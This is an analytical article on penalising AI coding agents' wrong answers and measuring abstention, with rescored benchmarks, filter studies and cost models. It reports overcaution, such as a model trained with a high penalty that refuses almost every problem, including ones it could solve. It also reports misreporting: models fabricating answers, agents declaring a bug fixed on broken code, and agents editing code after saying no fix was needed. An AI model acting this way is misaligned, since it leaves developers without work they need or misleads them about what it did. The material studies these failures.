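Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers and telling the model the penalty before it answers. Some human exams deduct points this way, including India's JEE engineering entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT. They call a question that states its penalty an "open rubric". They want to add these instructions to existing benchmarks such as SWE-bench, because few leaderboards include separate tests for made-up answers. The journal version of their paper corrects the penalty that the preprint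 gave for a 75% confidence threshold.

To test the idea, the researchers gave SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a simple safeguard: the model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges that its two answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard lowered every model's score, and GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%. With a stated penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, the safeguard raised every model's score, and GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30 points per question.

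This shows that accuracy scores can make a useful safeguard look harmful, but not that any company rejected a safeguard for that reason. The safeguard would probably work less well for coding agents, since Mehta's agents often made the same mistake on every run.

The proposal has limits that its authors acknowledge. People rarely tell an assistant how sure it has to be, so a test that states a confidence threshold differs from ordinary use. Sorting responses into right, wrong or abstained also provides no category for a hedged answer like "I would guess this, but check the time zones", which could save a developer a lot of checking.

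It's also not obvious that coding tests should penalize every failed attempt. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, supports penalties in tests of knowledge but notes that when coding new features, an attempt can be useful even if it might not work. A penalty could discourage drafts that are wrong but partly reusable. This objection is weaker for a bug fix that looks finished, because a developer may merge it without noticing the fault.

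### Rescoring four coding agents

Mehta's submit and resolve rates can be used to calculate how a penalty for wrong submissions would change each agent's score. The score is the agent's resolve rate minus the penalty times the share of its runs that end in a wrong submission. Claude, for example, gets 65 − 32k points per 100 runs with a penalty of k. The table uses the penalties from the three cases in the cost model: 0.6 if developers catch every error, 1.2 if they miss a fifth of errors and each missed error wastes 240 minutes, and 4.2 if each missed error wastes 1,000 minutes.

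| Model | Wrong patches per 100 runs | No penalty | Penalty 0.6 | Penalty 1.2 | Penalty 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32 | 65 | 46 | 27 | −69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 50 | 38 | 26 | −34 |
| GPT-5 | 56 | 44 | 10 | −23 | −191 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81 | 18 | −31 | −79 | −322 |

An agent that never submitted anything would score zero in every column. GPT-5 scores below zero once the penalty passes 0.79, and Llama does once it passes 0.22. Claude stays above zero up to a penalty of about 2.0, and Gemini up to about 2.5.

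One point equals the time a right answer saves, which is 51 minutes in the cost model's example. With the 1.2 penalty, Claude would save developers about 23 hours per 100 tasks compared with getting no answer, while GPT-5 would waste about 20 hours. Ordinary scoring puts GPT-5 only 21 points behind Claude and doesn't show that GPT-5 might waste more time than it saves.

Gemini overtakes Claude when the penalty passes 1.25, because it submits fewer wrong patches. Using the less rounded rates in Mehta's appendices, the threshold is nearer 1.3. Even that figure is imprecise, because with only 50 tasks Gemini's true submit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 80%. With the other rates unchanged, the threshold would be about 0.7 at a submit rate of 60% and 7.5 at 80%.

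A bigger reason not to credit Gemini with good judgment is that it may have been stuck in a loop in some of the runs where it submitted no patch. There were about 75 such runs out of 250, and 25 of them were on five tasks where it never submitted anything. Mehta calls these failures "honest abstention", but a program that looks for repeated sequences of commands flagged all five tasks. An agent stuck in a loop hasn't decided that its patch is too risky, and it can't tell the developer what it tried or why it stopped, as an agent should when it abstains.

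The distinction affects the ranking too. Suppose an update stopped the loops and those 25 runs produced wrong patches instead. Gemini would fix exactly as many bugs as before, but its wrong patches would rise from 20 to 30 per 100 runs, and it would overtake Claude only if the penalty were above 7.5. A scoring rule that counts every missing patch as an abstention would give Gemini a lower score after the update, even though some of its earlier apparent abstentions were malfunctions.

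The calculation also assumes that the agents would behave the same way with a penalty as without one. If Mehta had told the agents about a penalty, one with good judgment might have withheld its doubtful patches and scored higher.

### Do models follow a stated penalty?

The evidence so far suggests models follow stated penalties poorly. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models using Kalai and colleagues' wording and 1,000 short factual questions. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on an average of 20% of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%.

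The models were responding to how the prompt described the option of abstaining, and hardly at all to the threshold, so that increase doesn't show that they had learned to weigh the risk of being wrong. With the extra line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by only 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, it lowered the rate by 5.5 points.

To check whether the models were simply unable to estimate their own chance of being right, Moon gave them the probability. If a proposed answer had a stated 70% chance of being correct, for example, a model should give it at a threshold of 50% and abstain at 90%. Even with this information, the models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

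Larger models do somewhat better. The four in Kalai and colleagues' experiment abstained more often as the threshold rose, but they still guessed far too much. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by answering nothing. Models can also abstain too often. Moon describes a study by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. That would be sensible only if it had less than a 10% chance of being right on nearly half the questions.

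Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from multiple-choice mathematics questions, so that the right response was to abstain. On questions it had consistently answered correctly in their original form, GPT-5-mini chose one of the remaining wrong options 13.1% of the time with a penalty of 0.5, 12.8% with a penalty of 1 and 13.2% with a penalty of 2. The wording of the instruction had a larger effect, with the rate rising to 23.5% when the prompt mentioned the penalty but not the possibility that every option was wrong.

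These flat results are weaker evidence than they look. A right answer in this test was worth 4 points, so the three penalties correspond to confidence thresholds for answering of only 11%, 20% and 33%. A model that was 60% sure of a wrong option should have chosen it in all three cases. Its mistake would be overconfidence, not a failure to account for the penalty. Moon's thresholds cover a much wider range, so they provide a better test.

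All of these experiments used short questions, so they don't show how a coding agent would respond to a penalty for bad patches, and coding could well be harder. In Kaddour and colleagues' test, agents' estimates barely distinguished correct patches from wrong ones, so even an agent that followed the rule perfectly would often misjudge which patches to withhold. Adding one sentence about penalties to SWE-bench's instructions probably wouldn't change agents' behavior much.

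A benchmark with stated penalties would expose this weakness and give companies a reason to fix it, so the weakness isn't a reason to reject the proposal. But a higher abstention rate alone is poor evidence of improvement. Moon recommends also reporting whether a model's decisions change with the threshold and which questions it chooses to answer.

### A test that deducts points

Artificial Analysis already runs a test with a penalty. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering and other fields. The score is

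100 × (right − wrong) / total questions

The test deducts one point for a wrong answer and gives zero for an abstention or a partly correct answer. This penalty is equivalent to a 50% confidence threshold. The instructions tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but they don't state the size of the penalty. The test therefore meets Kalai and colleagues' standard for how to score answers, but not their standard for telling the model how it will be scored.

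The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 10 incorrectly, and abstains on the other 30. Its score is 50 and its hallucination rate is 10/40, or 25%.

In the first results, from November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best scored 4.8. A model that refused every question would have come fourth. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, with 39% of the questions right, but its hallucination rate was 81%, which works out to a score of about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% right, but its hallucination rate was 26%, which works out to a better score of about −6. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may be harsh and suggest 0.5 as an alternative.

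Newer models do far better. Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first, with a score of 54, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that dropped questions most models could answer. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but scores 46, so it must have got about 22% of the questions wrong. Carbon's score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable would therefore rank higher under pass-or-fail scoring, but Carbon would lead if a wrong answer lost more than about half the credit that a right answer earns.

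Models differ widely in how often they guess. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate in October, at 4%. In November, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest reasoning setting. These rates exclude the questions a model gets right, so Astra answered fewer than 59% of all questions wrongly. A low rate doesn't guarantee a high score. Argon wasn't among the top three, so it scored at most 46 and got at most about 48% of the questions right.

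According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the hallucination rate of OpenAI's models at the highest setting fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. (The questions changed in October, so the 51% isn't directly comparable with the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.) The drop is some evidence against the view that accuracy-based leaderboards hold back progress on made-up answers. But companies also have a growing incentive to do well on tests that penalize wrong answers. Artificial Analysis now counts AA-Omniscience as one of nine tests in its main index of AI ability, which is close to what Kalai and colleagues wanted.

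### Why knowledge questions are a poor guide to debugging

AA-Omniscience covers software and reports results by programming language. But a typical question is which version of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, first let a particular function accept an empty list. The expected answer is 1.5.0, and graders must mark "1.5" as wrong. Another question is which command-line option has the same effect as a certain Python setting.

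The models must answer from memory, without documents or tools. A coding agent can usually look up a version number or run a command, and a developer can do the same to check the answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model with a search engine still has an incentive to guess when the search finds nothing useful. Still, an agent that often guesses in a memory test might make few wrong guesses in practice if it looks things up before editing the code.

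Many costly coding errors occur even when the agent can recall the relevant facts. In the billing example, the agent might have correctly stated that India is five and a half hours ahead of UTC, but it stored the offset as a whole number of hours and never tested an Indian payment. Asking it for India's time zone wouldn't have revealed this fault.

Jackson and colleagues also filtered the questions for difficulty by trying them on leading models, so the hallucination rate describes how a model handles hard questions and doesn't estimate how often a developer will get a wrong answer during an ordinary day's work. The fixed penalty doesn't reflect how much time an error would waste. A wrong option name that causes an immediate error message and a wrong default that corrupts data for weeks would each lose one point.

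The test may still be useful for assessing agents. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with less knowledge but a low hallucination rate could suit work with tools, because a model that recognizes a gap in its knowledge can look up the missing fact. Finding out whether that saves debugging time would require comparing models' hallucination rates with the faults in their patches.

### Patches that pass the tests but shouldn't be merged

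In the rescored results, every patch that passes SWE-bench's tests counts as right. Mehta acknowledges that those tests can be incomplete. A patch can also work correctly and still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers, who decide what goes into the code. It might duplicate an existing function, ignore the project's style or make the program harder to change. Objections like these may partly explain why developers in METR's 2025 trial rejected most of the AI's changes.

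Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent, designed the FrontierCode 2.0 benchmark around this problem. According to Artificial Analysis, the benchmark has 132 tasks in real open-source projects and scores each change by whether a maintainer would merge it. Artificial Analysis includes it in its main index, so a headline ranking now partly reflects a standard closer to a reviewer's.

A stricter standard can change which agent scores higher. Suppose, for illustration, that maintainers would reject one in five of the patches that passed Mehta's tests. Claude would then have 52 acceptable patches and 45 unacceptable ones per 100 runs, and Gemini would have 40 and 30. With a penalty of 1, Claude's score would fall from 33 to 7 and Gemini's from 30 to 10. Gemini would overtake Claude once the penalty exceeded 0.8, instead of 1.25.

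This calculation is too harsh if the maintainers' objections are minor. Renaming a variable may take two minutes, while finding a hidden fault may take days, and a single penalty treats the two patches alike. Raising the standard for success also doesn't penalize wrong answers. If a benchmark gives zero both for an unacceptable patch and for no patch, an agent still loses nothing by submitting its worst guess.

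The same is true of a legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs with the company Harvey. It gives no credit to work that meets every requirement but contains a serious made-up claim. Withholding credit is right, but a lawyer who receives such work still has to find the false claim, and would have been better off with no work at all.

### Does any evaluation count human minutes?

None of these benchmarks measures the time people spend after a wrong answer. Artificial Analysis publishes the cost and duration of its tests, and Mehta reports costs, but these figures cover only the model's own work. Mehta's average cost was $0.62 for a GPT-5 run and $3.56 for a Gemini run. If a developer's time costs $1 a minute, three extra minutes spent on GPT-5's patch would cancel the difference.

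The GDPval study by Patwardhan and colleagues comes closest to charging for a wrong answer, because its calculation includes experts' reviewing time. But it uses the same reviewing time for good and bad attempts and leaves out errors that reviewers miss.

Benchmark organizers could measure part of the debugging cost directly by giving developers a random sample of each agent's submissions, without saying which were wrong, and timing how long they took to reach an acceptable fix. Fifty submissions at an hour each would take 50 hours per agent, which is expensive but feasible for a major benchmark. Hidden tests could then show which errors the developers had missed. Estimating the later cost of those errors would require other data, such as a company's incident records.

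These measurements would matter most when two agents make the same number of mistakes. Suppose each submits 20 wrong patches. One agent's patches all crash immediately, and a developer discards each after five minutes, 100 minutes in total. The other agent's patches look right, and four reach customers and each take up 1,000 minutes of people's time. A fixed penalty per wrong patch would deduct the same number of points from both, although the second agent wasted at least 40 times as much time.

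Until benchmarks include such measurements, they could at least report how many answers were right, how many were wrong and how often the agent abstained, with crashes and loops listed separately. A team could then score each agent using a penalty for wrong answers that suits its own work.

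## Can assistants be made to decline, and would that save time?

Researchers can make AI systems decline much more often through instructions, filters or training, but hardly any have checked whether this saves developers time. In one small experiment, programmers finished a short task about 40 seconds sooner, but the tool they used marked doubtful code instead of withholding it. The main difficulty is that systems that decline more often also withhold correct answers.

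### Why token probabilities are a weak warning

A language model writes code one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. A tool could average these probabilities over a program and decline to answer when the average is low. But a token's probability reflects how predictable the text is, and predictable code can be wrong. Correct code can also contain improbable tokens. For example, a new variable could have dozens of sensible names, so each name has a low probability.

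*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) describes two AI-written programs for the same exercise. One correctly compares every pair of items in a list, and the other compares only neighboring items. Their average token probabilities are about the same.

The researchers tested 17 possible warning signals on four small open models and two sets of short Python exercises. The signals included token probabilities, disagreement between repeated attempts, and a second opinion from a language model. They scored each signal by its AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that it gives a random failing program a higher risk score than a random working one. The best signal for each model and set of exercises scored only 0.60 to 0.70, where guessing would score 0.5, and no signal was best in every case. The agents that overestimated their own success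 in Kaddour and colleagues' test did no better, scoring 0.51 to 0.64 on the same measure.

A signal this weak is worth using only if errors waste enough time. Suppose a model writes 60 right programs and 40 wrong ones, and the signal has an AUC of 0.70. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that withholds 20 of the wrong programs also withholds about 14 right ones. In the earlier example, a right answer saves 51 minutes and a wrong one loses 29 if no errors escape. The filter then avoids 580 minutes of losses but gives up 714 minutes of savings. If one error in five escapes and wastes 240 minutes, a wrong answer loses 61 minutes on average, so the filter avoids 1,220 minutes of losses and saves time overall.

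A confidence signal can also be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. On a harder benchmark, the model CodeLlama's average token probability was 0.956 on failing programs and 0.943 on working ones. It solved 6.5% of those tasks, but none of the programs in its most confident tenth worked. On one set of easier exercises, keeping only the most confident tenth raised the share of working programs from 46% to 66%. A company that chose its threshold using easy exercises could therefore show developers the answers least likely to work on hard ones.

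Rathnasuriya and Yang also told the models to answer only if they were more than 95% confident, and otherwise to reply "I don't know". When asked for a program to check whether a number is the difference of two squares, OpenCoder answered anyway, with a program that checks for a sum of two squares. The paper reports the same tendency in all four models but doesn't report how often they declined. Larger models, or agents that can run their code, might do better.

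### Permission to do nothing

Instructions work better when the agent has something it can check. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified after applying the correct fix to the code. Their test resembles Mehta's, which used ten fixed bugs, but it doesn't penalize agents for adding tests or comments. Reports of bugs that are already fixed are common in practice, as duplicates can make up to 49% of bug reports.

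The five models made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases. The researchers then varied the instructions for two of the models. This table shows how often each model correctly left the code alone:

| Instructions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
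| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Telling agents to reproduce the bug was not enough to prevent unnecessary edits. With the last two instructions, Claude stated about equally often that the bug was already fixed (in 79.5% and 81% of runs), but with the third it was more likely to edit the code anyway. Explicitly giving it the option to change nothing reduced these edits. Giving GPT-5.4 mini more computing time to reason had no significant effect.

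The instruction did not reduce the number of ordinary bugs that the agents fixed, but it led to more mistakes when an earlier fix had failed. For 150 tasks, Gloaguen and colleagues first applied a faulty patch from a weaker model, so the code still needed work. Given only the bug report, Claude wrongly left the code unchanged in 70.7% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. When the agents also had the option to report that the bug was gone, the rates rose to 81.3% and 93.6%.

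Most of the extra abstentions replaced edits that would have failed. Per 100 of these tasks, Claude's unsuccessful edits fell from about 21 to 13 and its successful repairs from 9 to 6. For GPT-5.4 mini, unsuccessful edits fell from about 17 to 4 and successful repairs from 5 to 3. The drops in successful repairs are small enough that they could be due to chance.

The abstentions can still cause harm. Agents were instructed to report that the bug was gone, so an agent that does this on broken code gives the developer a confidently wrong answer without editing anything. The developer may close the report, and a customer may then run into the bug again. It would be safer for the agent to say that it could not reproduce the bug and list what it tried, because the developer could then see which cases it had missed.

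### Two agents with 22 errors each

An agent can act when it should abstain or abstain when it should act, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how often it makes each mistake. In *DOGBENCH*, Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026) measured both in a test on user documentation for software. An agent received a code change or a reported gap in the documentation and had to decide whether the documentation needed editing. In the main test, 82 of 117 cases needed an edit and 35 did not.

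| Agent's model | Needed changes missed | Unneeded changes made | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 13 | 6 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 25 | 28 |

Claude's errors were 17 missed changes and 5 unneeded ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol's were 4 missed and 18 unneeded. Each made 22 errors, so which model's decisions waste less time depends on which kind of error wastes more. Claude's waste less if an unneeded change wastes more time than a missed one, and GPT-5.6 Sol's waste less if the reverse is true.

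Suppose a missed change wastes 60 minutes because someone has to find the gap and write the text, while an unneeded change wastes 15 because a reviewer has to reject it. Claude's errors would then waste about 18 hours and GPT-5.6 Sol's about 8.5. If a missed change wastes 10 minutes and an unneeded one 30, Claude's errors would waste 5.3 hours and GPT-5.6 Sol's 9.7. GPT-5.5 made the most errors of the seven agents tested, but it would waste the least time if a missed change wasted more than seven times as many minutes as an unneeded one.

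Which model saves more time also depends on how many cases need a change. About 70% did in this test. If only 10% did, GPT-5.6 Sol would make many more unneeded changes, and it would beat Claude only if a missed change wasted more than 21 times as much time as an unneeded one. A team therefore needs to know how often its agent should abstain before it can use these error rates to choose between models.

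An assistant can also correctly decide to make a change and then make it badly. GPT-5.6 Sol edited the documentation in 78 of the 82 cases that needed it, but only 32 of those edits were free of critical defects. Claude edited it in 65 of the 82 cases, and 20 of its edits were free of critical defects.

### Filtering an agent's patches at Google

In *Abstain and Validate*, Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025) tested filters meant to prevent wasted attempts and bad patches, using Google's internal bug-fixing agent on 174 bugs that people had reported. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the bug report and estimates the agent's chance of success. The system skips the bug if the estimate is below 50%. After the agent finishes, the system runs existing tests on the patch. A language model then describes what a correct fix should do, without seeing the actual fix, and judges the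 patch against that description.

The agent attempted each bug 20 times, and 11% of its patches passed a hidden test. The last column of the table is an illustration, not a result from the study. It assumes that a developer checks one patch for each remaining bug and, as before, that a right patch saves 51 minutes and a wrong one loses 29.

| Filter | Bugs with a patch to show | Patches that pass | Developer hours saved (illustration) |
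|---|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% | −58 |
| Skip unpromising bugs | 39 | 21% | −8 |
| Also reject patches judged wrong | 33 | 29% | −3 |
| Instead keep only the top-scoring quarter of patches | 25 | 35% | −0.4 |
| Instead keep only the top-scoring tenth | 12 | 53% | +2.7 |

On these assumptions, the filters prevent a large loss of time but save very little compared with having no agent. Only the strictest setting exceeds the 36% break-even probability. If one error in five escaped and wasted 240 minutes, even that setting would lose about 20 minutes in total. Cambronero and colleagues did not measure how long developers spent reviewing, so the actual net effect on time is unknown.

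The filters also withheld much of the agent's good work. The agent had fixed about 47 of the bugs at least once in its 20 attempts, but the first filter let through only about 17 of them. In a separate calculation, the strictest patch filter showed a correct patch only 16% of the time. This loss is tolerable here because the agent rarely succeeds, but the same filter would throw away much of the benefit of an agent that fixes most bugs.

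Using both filters worked better than judging patches alone, even though the patch judge also had the bug report. Cambronero and colleagues suspect that seeing a patch makes a language model more likely to judge the attempt successful. In one case, a bug report asked for whole numbers without decimal places in a particular situation, but the agent removed the decimals everywhere. The judge wrongly accepted the patch because its own description of a correct fix left out that condition.

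### Hiding suggestions that developers would reject

Filters for inline completion usually predict whether the developer will accept a suggestion. In the Copilot records that Mozannar and colleagues studied, their filter could have hidden 25% of suggestions, about 95% of which the programmers had rejected. Those programmers saw about 100 suggestions an hour. If each takes about four seconds to check, hiding 25 of them would save roughly 100 seconds an hour, minus the time lost by hiding one or two that the programmer would have accepted.

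This estimate is rough because the researchers applied the filter to old records and didn't test it with programmers at work. They say a user study is needed to find out whether it would make programmers more productive. They also point out that a rejected suggestion may still have been useful, for instance by giving the programmer an idea.

JetBrains researchers de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026) tested filters on people at work in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, randomly assigning users of three programming languages to see filtered or unfiltered suggestions. The acceptance rate was 33% to 48% higher with the filter. The share of code that came from completions was 10% to 14% lower, though each drop could be due to chance. The study did not measure how long tasks took.

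A higher acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean that an assistant is more helpful. If a programmer accepts 30 of 100 suggestions and a filter hides 33 of the other 70, the acceptance rate rises from 30% to 45%, but the programmer gets the same code. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) reports that the acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2%. The number of accepted suggestions also rose, from 427 to 486, but the study compared two periods without a control group, so something other than the filter could have caused the increases.

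More importantly, these filters predict acceptance instead of correctness, so they may remove obviously bad code but leave the errors programmers are most likely to miss. Acceptance also depends on the programmer and what they are doing at the time. Mozannar and colleagues could predict it with 62% accuracy from usage records, and 84% when they also knew what the programmer had been doing, such as thinking or reading documentation. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that past acceptance by the same developer and in the same project helped predict the next decision.

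Choosing suggestions by predicted acceptance can make them worse. When Mozannar and colleagues used their model to choose how much of a known correct solution to show, it often selected a small fragment. With the first lines of the solution already in place, it selected a single token in at least 40 of 164 problems. A short fragment is more likely to be acceptable than a whole function, but it saves less typing.

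The company behind the Cursor editor uses live acceptances and rejections to train its completion system, according to de Moor and colleagues. This training can build the decision to show nothing into the model. Suppose an accepted suggestion earned three points, a rejected one lost one point, and showing nothing earned zero. The system would then score highest by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. But it would still earn three points for a wrong suggestion that the programmer accepted.

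### Marking doubtful code

A tool can also show all of its code and mark the parts that need checking. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, had 30 programmers correct faulty AI code in three tasks of up to ten minutes each. Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with low-probability tokens highlighted, and one with the tokens that programmers were most likely to edit highlighted.

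| Highlights | Average time | Share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.28 minutes | 38% |
| Low-probability tokens | 9.58 minutes | 30% |
| Likely edits | 8.61 minutes | 50% |

Highlighting low-probability tokens did not help. It often marked correct code, such as the word that begins a function, and missed obvious faults. Programmers were significantly faster when the tool instead highlighted the code they were likely to edit. The 40-second advantage over no highlights was less certain, and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. But anyone who ran out of time was counted as taking ten minutes, which may have hidden part of the benefit.

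The predicted edits were also unrealistically good. Vasconcelos and colleagues had asked six other programmers to correct the same code, and highlighted the tokens that at least four of them had changed. A real tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody had corrected yet. The study therefore shows that accurate highlights may save time, but not that a tool can produce them.

Even accurate highlights can miss an error. In one task, the AI code converted a number to base 7 but added an extra zero, and the only highlight was on that zero. Deleting the zero made all the tests pass, but the program still failed in a case the tests didn't cover. A developer who trusted the highlight would have had no reason to keep looking.

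### Training models to abstain

Training can make a model abstain without special instructions. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, did this with a single question, which asked the price of a payphone call but left out the rate for the first 16 minutes. They told one copy of a small open model to abstain if a question was unanswerable, then trained a second copy, without that instruction, to bring its token probabilities closer to the first copy's.

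After ten adjustments, the model declined to answer 86.1% of unanswerable questions in mathematics, history and science, up from 47%. With the instruction alone, it declined 74.8%. But the trained model's accuracy on answerable questions fell from 90.6% to 87.1%, and it declined 3.2% of them, up from none.

Before training, the model often identified the missing information in its written reasoning but made up an answer anyway. Gloaguen and colleagues' agents similarly edited code after stating that the bug was already fixed. Training may help with this kind of failure, but it is less likely to help with the Indian time-zone fault in the billing example, where the agent had no missing fact to identify and wrongly concluded that the patch was complete.

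Other researchers train models with a penalty for wrong answers, but its size can be hard to get right. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes experiments with a small model and school mathematics problems. The model initially got about 70% of its answers right, so a penalty of 2.34 points would make guessing and abstaining score the same on average. After training, the model abstained on only 3% of problems when the penalty was about 1.9, but on at least 99% when it was about 9.4. That 99% included every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

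The higher penalty made answering worthwhile only above 90% accuracy. The model's accuracy on the problems it answered rose during training, but reached only about 80% before the model stopped answering almost entirely. It had learned to abstain in general instead of learning which problems it could solve. A coding tool with this behavior would submit few wrong patches, but it would be useless because it would submit almost no patches at all.

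*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for abstaining gave direct control over the balance between accuracy and made-up answers. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), a model trained with a penalty of 1 answered 42.2% of questions correctly and 9.4% incorrectly. These results may not hold for larger models or other training methods.

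*Honesty over Accuracy* also tested a single model trained to follow whatever penalty the prompt stated. Changing the stated penalty had much less effect than training a separate model for each penalty. This is a problem for coding tools, which need a different threshold for a prototype than for a payment system.

### Measuring the time saved

The number of answers withheld isn't enough to calculate the time saved by abstention, because people react to the change. JetBrains also tested a model that decides whether to generate a suggestion. It blocked about 20% of requests, but each user received only 13.8% fewer generated suggestions, because people's changed behavior created new opportunities for completions. Users of coding agents could likewise lose some of the time saved by repeating their requests after an abstention.

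A trial could randomly assign bugs to the same agent with or without a filter, and measure how long developers took to reach an acceptable fix. It would have to include the bugs for which the filter withheld the patch. If researchers timed only the patches that developers saw, Google's strictest filter would look excellent, because the results would cover 12 promising bugs and exclude the 162 that somebody still had to fix.
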